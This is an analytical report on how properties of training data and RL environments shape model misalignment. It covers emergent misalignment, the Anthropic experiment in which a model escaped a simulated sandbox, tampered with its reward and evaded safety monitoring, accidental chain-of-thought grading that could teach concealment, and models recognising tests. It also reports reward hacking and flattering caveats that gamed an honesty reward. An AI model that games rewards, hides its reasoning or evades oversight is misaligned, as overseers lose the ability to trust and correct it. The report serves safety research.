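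Later training also reduced the benefit. After fine-tuning on a small set of attractive and entirely safe images, the rate of unsafe images from the model trained without any rose from 16.6 to 25.3 per cent, although it remained safer than the others. Contamination made no measurable difference for innocent requests. Every model answered these with unsafe images about 1 per cent of the time, so a developer who tested only typical use would see no reason to act on the data.

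Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality. For this hazard, a developer can remove the flagged images before the run and has little reason to wait until they reach a threshold. A trigger is more useful for checking that the filter ran and that its error rate is acceptable.

### Narrow bad examples that spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets around a model's refusals. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) explains that the affected model can still refuse direct harmful requests while its answers to open-ended questions get worse. A safety test that only counts refusals could therefore miss the misalignment.

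Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong car advice, one model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and it is also harder for reviewers to spot.

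To measure how much bad data causes misalignment, the team mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions, always with 6,000 examples in total, and tested each fine-tuned model on 44 questions. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health answers were subtly wrong. With insecure code, it appeared only at 75 per cent, and the effect was still mild.

A single limit on "bad examples" would therefore suit one subject and not another. The experiment also can't show whether the share or the count of bad examples matters, because the total number of examples never changed. In the health mixture, 25 per cent meant 1,500 wrong answers. The same 1,500 in a set of 60,000 would make up only 2.5 per cent, and the experiment doesn't show whether the misalignment would still appear. Wang and colleagues warn against reading 25 per cent as a lower bound, since earlier poisoning studies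 changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions.

#### A warning sign at 5 per cent

The researchers also examined the models' activations, the large sets of numbers a model computes while processing text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, to break these down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable themes. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

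Their explanation is that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and repeatedly retrieved stories about villains and domination. A filter strict enough to remove these stories would also remove a good deal of ordinary fiction.

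In the mixing experiments, the toxic persona feature became markedly more active when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, even though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. A threshold based on the feature would have given a warning well before one based on behaviour, but only after some fine-tuning.

#### The same data in different models

The effect of a given dataset also depends on the model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) replicated the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The two were among the largest, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters. Models that were better aligned beforehand tended to deteriorate more. Other datasets affect a wider range of models. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations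 of extreme sports produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. A developer who tested insecure code on a small open model to set a limit could wrongly conclude that no limit was necessary.

This kind of damage takes little data to repair. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on correct code. Fewer than 150 examples brought its misalignment score down to 0.1 per cent. Correct health advice lowered the score almost as far, to 0.5 per cent, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the one fine-tuned on correct code.

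These results support a low threshold with a mild response. If a sample of fine-tuning answers contains 5 per cent errors, a developer can hold the run, correct the answers and lose little. Stopping a whole training programme over the same error rate would be hard to justify. Wang and colleagues recommend putting the most effort into checking data near the end of training.

### Dangerous knowledge

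Some material is hazardous because it is accurate and well written. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about potentially dangerous biology before pre-training would durably keep that knowledge out of the model. They focused mainly on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

Their filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that a model had drawn up from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the dataset, so more than 90 per cent of documents were handled with very little computation. In the second stage, a small classifier separated the hazardous documents from harmless biology among those that remained. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

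The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything that the word list flagged. This took out 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main pre-training stage and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage. When the team used the classifier in the final stage, the second figure fell to 4.96 per cent. The share of final-stage documents counted as "hazardous" was therefore about 9 or 5 per cent, depending on the filter. Neither number estimates how much of the text would help someone to cause harm, because the team deliberately removed some harmless text to avoid missing hazardous text.

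The team trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the filtered and unfiltered data. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, in which models could not compare the possible answers. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

The effect of filtering also lasted through further training. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, whereas fine-tuning had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, is applied after pre-training and scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

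Resistance to 10,000 steps is still a modest computational barrier, because the attack took about 17 hours on two processors. The researchers expect good data to be harder for an attacker to obtain. The dataset and tests they used are fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material, yet cost their creators more than $200,000 to build.

A model trained on filtered data can still use information it receives later. The filtered models did well when the test question came with a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter removed, if that information is easy to find online. Combining such passages with hostile fine-tuning defeated every defence tested.

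The results bear on the objection that a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless parts. These models evidently couldn't do this well enough to pass the test. But they were small, and the test consisted of factual questions, which give little opportunity for such reasoning. A much larger model might be able to infer the missing knowledge.

Stopping a run before it starts makes the most sense when the hazard is dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small subset of the training documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. After pre-training, the developer has only weaker remedies. A suitable trigger would hold the run until staff had filtered the data and measured how many known hazardous documents the filter missed. The percentage of documents removed would be a poor measure of the hazard, because the filter would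 remove a large share of a collection of medical journals but could remove only a small share of an ordinary web crawl that contained the few documents that matter.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Web text includes many stories and discussions about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes models behave the same way. Their baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. They trained one variant on data with most discussion of AI removed. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, that showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

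They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Some scenarios came from articles and others from textbooks. The synthetic documents covered only the article scenarios, so the textbook scenarios show whether the effect generalised.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
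| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% text on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% text on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added text about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not extend to the textbook scenarios, while the same amount of text about aligned AI had a large effect on those scenarios and the others. The text about aligned AI often described a system that considered a harmful action and decided against it, so a filter that counted mentions of AI deception could easily flag both sets of documents.

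After post-training (the fine-tuning and preference training that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant), however, the model trained with extra text about misaligned AI was less misaligned than the unfiltered baseline. A threshold on such text would have stopped a run whose final model was, by this measure, an improvement. The model trained with text about aligned AI kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the baseline.

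Timing also mattered. Adding 500 million synthetic tokens in the last 1 per cent of pre-training changed the models' choices more than spreading about eleven times as many over the whole of it, although this clear pattern held only before post-training. The late tokens made up about 0.09 per cent of all the training text, so a limit of 0.5 per cent over the whole run would have stopped the variant with the weaker effect and passed the one with the stronger effect. Tice and colleagues also report that some versions with text about misaligned AI still showed an increase after post-training.

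They trained each variant only once, because of the cost, and tested it with two-way choices in imagined scenarios. The 42-point gap between the variants with good and bad examples is too large to dismiss easily. The 6-point rise from the text about misaligned AI is much weaker evidence, especially because it disappeared in the other set of scenarios.

### When some bad data helps

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) goes further and argues for leaving toxic text in. In its experiments, raising the share of toxic text in the pre-training data from 0 to 20 per cent made the model's output more toxic before any correction. But the model trained on 10 per cent toxic data responded better to later correction than the one trained on clean data. With a weak adjustment to its activations, it became less toxic than all the alternatives tested, with the least damage to its text prediction.

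The proposed reason is that a model has to represent toxicity clearly before later training can steer the model away from it. This seems to conflict with the success of *Deep Ignorance*, but O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in how much precise knowledge is needed. A tendency to insult people needs none, and a model may resist it better if it has learned to recognise it. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model that never saw the facts can't easily supply them. The idea is still a hypothesis, and the toxicity experiments used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

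The image study does not refute this. Models trained on more unsafe images did remain less safe after fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning was designed to make their images more beautiful and did not train them to avoid unsafe content.

If O'Brien and colleagues are right, a high level of hazardous knowledge in the data should trigger its removal before training, while a high level of toxic language should trigger a review of whether the planned safety training can make use of it. Automatically deleting the toxic text might make the model harder to correct.

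### Predicting the effect before training

Counting bad documents leaves out how the particular model will respond to them. Several recent methods run the data through the model before training and use its activations to estimate what it would learn.

#### Persona vectors

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one such method, based on what they call persona vectors. A developer chooses a trait, such as flattery, and has the model answer a set of questions twice, once instructed to flatter and once instructed not to. The developer then averages the model's activations over each set of answers and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v, that represents flattery inside the model.

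The developer then runs the training answers through the model and measures how far their activations lie along v. Since some questions invite flattery from anyone, the developer also has the model write its own answers to the same questions and measures those. The difference is the predicted shift:

shift = average of v · h(training answers) − average of v · h(model's own answers)

Here h is the average activation over an answer. Suppose the training answers average 2.1 along the flattery direction and the model's own answers average 0.4. The shift is the difference, 1.7, so fine-tuning should make the model more inclined to flatter. If the shift were near zero, the data would be about as flattering as the model already is, and training on them should change little. Chen and colleagues found that this shift tracked the change in the trait after fine-tuning.

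The method requires someone to name the trait in advance. An average can also hide a few extreme examples. If 250 documents in a set of 10 million each scored 10 points above the rest, they would raise the average by only 0.00025 points. A developer looking for poison would have to inspect the highest-scoring documents individually, and might still find nothing if the hidden behaviour were unrelated to the chosen trait.

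#### Goodfire's method

*Predictive Data Debugging*, from Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models, describes a method that does not need a list of traits. It applies to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses preference data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, to shift a model towards the preferred ones. Goodfire runs the pairs through a model whose features it has already interpreted and records the concepts that the model represents while processing them. From these it predicts which behaviours DPO will strengthen or weaken, and traces each prediction to the clusters of pairs responsible. The developer can then remove or rewrite those pairs, or adjust the training.

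The company reports an R² of 0.9 between its predictions and what the model learned, meaning that the predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the measured changes. This is the company's own figure, and predictions that fit well overall could still be wrong about a particular behaviour, including the one dangerous change that a dataset causes.

Its case studies are more persuasive, because they concern Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that its creators had assembled with care. Training on Dolci made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of the problem to pairs in which the request was framed as fiction and the preferred answer complied. The models also learned to give more web links on sensitive subjects, almost all of them invented. And they became more flattering when asked nonsensical physics questions,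 a change that Goodfire's general test of flattery had not detected.

Goodfire also planted a fault to test whether the method could find it. The company added mentions of goblins to some of the preferred answers, and the trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including in unrelated contexts. The method identified the cause, and the company removed the effect. This was an easier test than real poisoning, because the fault affected many responses and the investigators knew it was there.

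Goodfire could not always correct the faults it found. Its interventions only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics. The published method so far covers DPO, and the company plans to extend it to other kinds of fine-tuning and to reinforcement learning.

#### Using a prediction as a trigger

A data trigger could be based on a predicted shift. The developer might require a review when a dataset's predicted effect on compliance with harmful requests exceeds that of any dataset it has previously accepted. This rule would reflect the data's effect more directly than a percentage of flagged documents does, and would point reviewers to the examples they should read. It would suit fine-tuning and preference data much better than pre-training data, because pre-training starts without a competent model to run the data through.

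The trial fine-tuning suggested above for model-written data could back up the prediction, especially if the developer compares the copies' features as well as their answers. When Wang and colleagues ranked 2.1 million features by how much they had increased after fine-tuning, without using their misalignment questions, the toxic persona and three related features were among the top 100. A person would have had to recognise which features on that list were worrying.

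Any such prediction applies to one model at one point in its training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs that a model's activations on test questions, before it was fine-tuned on bad data, could predict how badly it would answer those questions afterwards. The outcome therefore depended partly on what the model was like before it saw the data. A developer would have to repeat the prediction for each new base model, even if the dataset had not changed.

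## Defective tasks and scoring errors in reinforcement learning

A model's learning is easiest to predict from a dataset when the dataset is complete. In reinforcement learning it never is, because the model keeps producing new attempts and the developer may change the environments during the run. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barred faulty environments from training until staff had repaired them. Among developers' current practices, this is the closest to a data trigger.

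### How a defective task teaches cheating

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes a disproportionate amount of misaligned behaviour to environments where a model can cheat or can succeed only by cheating. For example, a model might be trained to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. The model can cheat if it can edit the tests. If a mistake in one test makes every correct program fail, cheating is the only way to succeed.

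Impossible tasks can do more damage than merely exploitable ones because many RL methods compare each attempt's score with the average for the same task, then strengthen whatever the above-average attempts did in proportion to the difference. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of three tasks, and the grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Task | Honest successes | Successes by cheating | Failures | Average score | Share of the upward push that goes to cheating |
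|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Solvable, but open to cheating | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Impossible without cheating | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 100% |

In the solvable task, the cheating attempt and the four honest successes each score 0.5 above the average. In the impossible task, the one cheating attempt scores 0.9 above the average, and the nine honest attempts each score 0.1 below it. Training therefore discourages all nine, including any in which the model truthfully reported that it could not do the task.

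A trigger based on the number of defective environments would count these two tasks equally, without accounting for how often the run uses each environment or how often the model finds the flaw. A flaw doesn't affect what the model learns until an attempt exploits it. Once every attempt exploits it, all the scores are equal and the task stops changing the model, but by then the model has learned to cheat.

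### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. Since that model, the company has been building tools to monitor what its models learn in RL. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during a run.

In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking during the RL run for Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in their instructions, but the model had carried the habit over to tasks that didn't. It had also learned to pile up disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments to prevent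 it from learning them again.

A check for broken tasks would probably have missed both problems, because neither an instruction that mentions a reviewer nor a reward for honesty is a defect. The problems became visible only in the model's attempts, so monitoring has to continue after the environments pass inspection. Anthropic gives no numerical threshold for its decision to roll back. The rollback discarded little training because staff noticed early, and it would have discarded far more if they had noticed as late as they did with Sonnet 3.7.

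By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. Monitors raised flags automatically, but a person had to rule on each one, and reward hacks and misconfigurations began to appear faster than the company repaired them. Such a backlog can keep a trigger from firing. Suppose a company adds 10,000 environments, its monitors flag 1,000 of them, and reviewers rule on 600 of the flags and confirm 300 faults. The confirmed faults amount to 3 per cent of the new environments, which is under a 5 per cent limit, but including the 400 undecided flags raises the figure to 7 per cent. A rule therefore has to specify how undecided flags count. The cautious option is to keep a flagged environment out of training until someone has ruled on it.

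Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts, in some of its runs. Staff traced this to several misconfigurations in the software that runs the environments, and found other problems there that had built up over time.

In April, Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, though the freeze did not itself halt training. One group of staff rebuilt the software so that every environment and reward now has to conform to a common specification, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process, and every repaired environment had to pass the new review, which Anthropic calls re-certification, before it could enter another training run.

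During the freeze, Anthropic found reward hacking, broken tasks, misconfigurations and other faults, and kept the affected environments out of training until staff had repaired them. In all, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the production mix. That is more than twice the 5 per cent limit in the invented run, so the rule would have delayed Anthropic's training. But Anthropic found this many faults only by searching harder than usual, in a mix that its automated review was already supposed to cover. A month earlier, the same environments might well have come in under the limit. The percentage of known faults therefore depends on how hard a team looks for them, and a team in a hurry to start its run has a reason not to look closely.

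Anthropic removes a flagged environment from the training mix until it has been repaired and re-certified, regardless of what percentage of environments are faulty. That percentage is more useful for judging the review process. If one environment in ten is found to be faulty after review, the other nine deserve less trust too, and a hold on the whole mix becomes reasonable. Anthropic imposed its freeze before it had the 10 per cent figure, because its reviewers were under strain and it had found errors in its software.

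The practice also depends on the people who review the flags. In some cases, Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the people who build the environments to make the monitors more precise. Greater precision should help, because reviewers who see many false alarms come to expect them. Stricter dismissal criteria won't help with the flawed environments that the monitors fail to flag.

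### The experiment with 80 hackable environments

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company suspected that defective environments were partly responsible. To study their effects, it deliberately trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 defective environments from its real stock. In each, either monitoring had caught a model reward hacking during at least one actual training run, or a quality review had found that a model could do so.

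Anthropic then tested this model in simulated situations. Some were based on a UK AI Security Institute test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Others were based on the July incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Another language model simulated the result of every command, so the model being tested could not harm any real system.

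The deliberately trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and attack other simulated systems, including the company's own and those of third parties. It would tamper with the program that calculated its reward. It gave advice on making biological weapons when a grader's scoring favoured it, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. Anthropic describes the model as strongly motivated to score well and prepared to do harm to achieve that. The effects went far beyond the kind of task used in training, as they did with the models that learned bad behaviour from insecure code.

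Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its publicly available models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier version is more informative because the two models differ only in the extra training. However, part of the change could in principle come from intensive training on any small set of tasks. A comparison with a model trained just as long on 80 environments without defects would show whether it does.

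The released models are a weaker comparison because they differ from the experimental model in many ways. Their training included environments designed to teach good behaviour, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce reward hacking. The released models may also have behaved better because they recognised the simulations more easily.

The experiment is good evidence that defective environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but it doesn't establish what share of them is too high. All 80 environments in the experiment were hackable. In the production mix, more than 10 per cent were flagged before the repairs, and the production models did not show the same behaviour. This doesn't show that 10 per cent is safe. The flags covered broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so the share of environments comparable to the 80 was probably smaller. The 80 were also unusually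 bad examples, since models had already exploited some of them in real runs. Anthropic also thinks that the defects remaining in its production training may have contributed to the July incidents.

To find a threshold, a developer would have to train several models on mixtures with, say, 1, 5, 10 and 25 per cent hackable environments. It would then have to repeat some runs with the same number of hackable environments but a larger number of sound ones, to learn whether the share or the number of hackable environments matters. The answer might still not apply to the next model, because a more capable model finds flaws that its predecessor missed. Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of misalignment, or even of these incidents.

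### Graders that saw the chain of thought

The chain of thought is useful for safety because a person or a monitoring program can read it and catch a model planning to cheat. This works only if training gives the model no incentive to hide its plans. Suppose a grader reads the reasoning along with the answer and gives a low score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model can then raise its score either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and training reinforces both. OpenAI had shown in earlier research that models can learn to conceal misbehaviour this way, so its policy was to keep the chain of thought out of grading.

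In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had broken this policy by mistake. A new automated system found the error in RL runs for several released models: GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well the chain of thought reveals what a model is doing), but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

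According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic's accident was larger, exposing the chain of thought in 8 per cent of attempts during RL for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

OpenAI had sent a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and revised it in response to criticism. OpenAI bases its claim that the accident did little harm mainly on two findings: graders that saw the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that did not, and the company's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

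#### A tiny share of a huge run

Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but describes a way in which serious damage could have escaped both measurements. Suppose that in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, the model's reasoning mentions a goal of gaining power. The grader marks down these attempts and is otherwise indifferent to the reasoning. The proportion of all attempts that it penalises for this reason is

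0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. Redwood Research prints a figure ten times as high, which appears to be a slip. Over the run, the model learns to leave such goals out of its reasoning, and nothing else in its reasoning changes. The average scores barely move, and neither does the monitorability score.

What the model learns depends on the number of penalised attempts as well as their share, which here was fifteen in a million. Redwood Research supposes that the whole run might have contained 10 trillion tokens. In that case, the penalised attempts would contain about 150 million tokens, all training the model towards the same behaviour.

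A grader with a slight but constant bias could have a similar effect across many more attempts. Suppose its score is

score = score for the task + ε × score for the reasoning

where the two scores on the right normally vary by the same amount, and ε is a small number that represents the influence of the reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that training on N attempts with this grader changes the reasoning about as much as training on ε × N attempts whose scores depend on the reasoning alone. If ε is 0.0001 and the run has a billion attempts (a number chosen only for illustration), the effect is that of 100,000 attempts scored purely on their reasoning. The small pushes add up because they all point in the same direction, whereas random differences between graders tend to cancel out. This proportional rule follows from a simple version of RL with small training steps. Redwood Research knows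 of no strong evidence against it, but suspects that the companies' own RL teams know much more.

OpenAI's comparison of graders was not sensitive enough to rule out such a bias. Two graders that never see the reasoning may still disagree, perhaps on 3 per cent of attempts, if their instructions differ slightly. If seeing the reasoning changed another 1 per cent of scores, nobody would notice. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, of which 1.5 per cent were affected, that 1 per cent would amount to 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research suggests a better measurement, which averages the scores from each type of grader over many versions of the instructions, then divides the gap between the averages by the normal spread of scores.

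The best evidence against this argument comes from OpenAI's further experiments on how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought. In all but one experiment, the grading affected more samples than in any released model, and still did not change the properties the researchers measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood Research finds this evidence compelling for those properties, but thinks a model might learn to leave out rare admissions of bad intentions much faster or slower than it learns to sound confident.

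Overall, Redwood Research judges that OpenAI's evidence removes 80 per cent of the concern that the accident added about deploying the affected models. If news of the accident had raised someone's estimate of the risk by 10 points, the evidence should bring the increase down to 2. The 80 per cent is a judgement, not a calculation, and it isn't the probability that the models are safe. Redwood Research says the case would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

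A model that had learned not to mention its general goals would probably still reveal a specific harmful plan in its reasoning while carrying it out, so the damage would not necessarily make the model impossible to monitor. The greater harm would be the loss of early evidence that something was wrong. Redwood Research estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident suppressed such evidence.

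#### What kind of trigger suits this error

A threshold of zero is practical for chain-of-thought leaks because the run's configuration determines whether a grader receives the reasoning, and a program can check this before the run starts. Correcting the configuration then takes almost no effort, so it is easy to justify holding any run that fails the check. Anthropic's common specification and OpenAI's detection system are both steps toward this approach.

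A leak that staff discover later calls for more judgement, because the remedy may be to discard weeks of training or withdraw a released model. Besides the share of affected attempts, reviewers need to know the number of attempts and how strongly the grader reacted, and to see sample reasoning from before and after the leak. OpenAI left the scale of its RL out of its report because that information is commercially sensitive, so outside readers could not convert the 1.5 per cent figure into a number of attempts. Redwood Research considered that number the most important fact, and a rule that required companies to disclose only percentages would omit it.

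### Flaws inherited from earlier models

A model's reasoning can be unreliable even if no grader saw its chain of thought during training. OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes new models on the outputs of older ones, and Redwood Research points out that if an older model has learned to leave things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn to do the same by imitation. GPT-5.5, for example, had no affected graders. But if its training data had included reasoning written by GPT-5.4 Thinking, inspecting GPT-5.5's own RL run would not reveal any such habit it had learned from that data.

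The older model's outputs might be harmful even if nobody had graded its reasoning. In a comment on the review, a reader suggests that fine-tuning on any written chains of thought could teach a model that its reasoning should look presentable. Grading only the final answers carries some risk too, because researchers have observed that when RL changes how a model writes its answers, it can also affect how the model writes its reasoning.

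Redwood Research thinks either inheritance or this spillover could easily have affected monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It therefore warns companies and campaigners against focusing too much on keeping the chain of thought out of grading. A zero threshold on leaks is worth having because it takes little effort, but a run that passes may still have a problem with its reasoning.

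Inherited flaws are also hard to remove. By the time OpenAI found its error, several generations of Instant models had gone through affected training, and any text they had written for later models was already in use. According to IT之家, OpenAI's September guidelines call for provenance records. These would help trace such text, but they would need to cover even models that seemed well aligned at the time, since companies may discover a flaw only after a model has helped train its successors.

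### OpenAI's guidelines for RL runs

OpenAI hopes the safety documentation in its September 2026 guidelines will develop into full safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. The company concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

The dataset reviews in the guidelines include repairs, as did Anthropic's work during its freeze. 卜 reports that AI agents should fix the defective RL environments they find. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi lists an analysis of earlier runs among the measures. This analysis could show developers which environments taught a previous model to cheat. The Indian Express adds that graders should penalise attempts to exploit the testing environment and should not see the model's reasoning.

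Penalising exploits may teach a model to exploit environments in ways that the grader doesn't detect, a risk similar to that of grading the chain of thought. When Anthropic built a program to detect escape attempts during RL, it modified the program to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. A developer can also reserve some monitors for measurement and never use their results in scoring. A trigger needs at least one such monitor, or the model will gradually learn to keep the reading low.

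Someone from another team then writes a dissenting report on the documentation, looking for gaps in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The developer should also have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem later undermines the safety case. A newly found security hole is one example of such a problem, but a batch of faulty environments could undermine the argument just as badly. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This rule depends on the model's actions and whether staff respond, and doesn't require anyone to judge the data.

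OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause of a serious incident by experiment, for instance by repeating part of the training without a suspected component. If that component were a group of environments, the experiment would show how much they had contributed to the misbehaviour. A collection of such results would give developers a much better basis for a threshold than the single data point from Anthropic's 80 environments.

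Thezvi thinks the guidelines are a good list of aims and that following them would put developers far ahead of current practice, but he doubts that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. In RL, this would mean recording attempts to cheat that earned no score. These failed attempts would give earlier warning than successful ones, because they show that the model is trying to cheat before it has found a flaw that works.

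#### Thresholds for recognising a test

The "blocking thresholds" in the guidelines concern a model's awareness that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it can pass every safety test and still be dangerous in use. Some models reason openly about whether they are being tested. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a model considered lying in a survey about power-seeking because nobody seemed able to check its answers, and then wondered whether a hidden evaluation might catch the lie.

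The Indian Express does not specify what these thresholds would block, and 卜 and thezvi mention only that developers should track the awareness. Crossing a threshold could plausibly block the RL run, the model's release to more users, or the use of the affected test results as evidence of safety. Blocking the run would prevent the model from becoming better at recognising tests. Blocking wider release would let training continue in a closed environment. Excluding the test results would require other evidence of safety, which might cause no delay if the developer already had some.

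According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. In September 2026 the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. OpenAI kept the base model and hoped to train it further with RL, which suggests that it saw RL as the stage at which to correct these problems.

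*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 even though it showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Either the blocking threshold was higher than the model's measured test awareness, or it applied to something other than release.

Thezvi also notes that GPT-6 Astra sometimes recognised tests without mentioning it. A threshold based on what a model writes would miss these cases. It could also make the problem worse if a developer trained the model to stop mentioning tests to get under the limit. A safer response to a high reading would be to review the environments and find which ones resemble tests so closely that they teach the model to look for a grader. Mythos Preview's notes to an absent reviewer were a mild case of this habit, and Anthropic corrected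 it by changing the environments.

In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test the claim that OpenAI's training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI with access to relevant training data and records of how staff intervened in training. Apollo will publish its findings on training incentives, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including some of the evidence behind its conclusions.

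## Laws, standards and proposals that already use training-data properties

OpenAI invited Apollo to examine its training data, but some laws and official standards require developers to describe or measure theirs. The mildest require only disclosure. Others use properties of the data to decide which models need closer scrutiny, and China's standards bar developers from training on a source if too much of its content is prohibited.

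### Disclosure in California and the European Union

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI systems to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but they don't have to say how much of the data is synthetic or which model generated it.

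This yes-or-no answer about synthetic data depends on a debatable definition. The law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that has some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. A model's rewrite of a web page easily fits this definition, but a textbook chapter that a model wrote from a short outline may not, even though the model supplied far more of the content. Most large developers now use some synthetic data, so a reader learns very little from a "yes".

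AB 2013 names no regulator and sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably rely on California's general law against unfair business practices. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to reveal trade secrets. The law's training-data summary is due when a system is released to the public, after training has ended, so it can influence only later runs.

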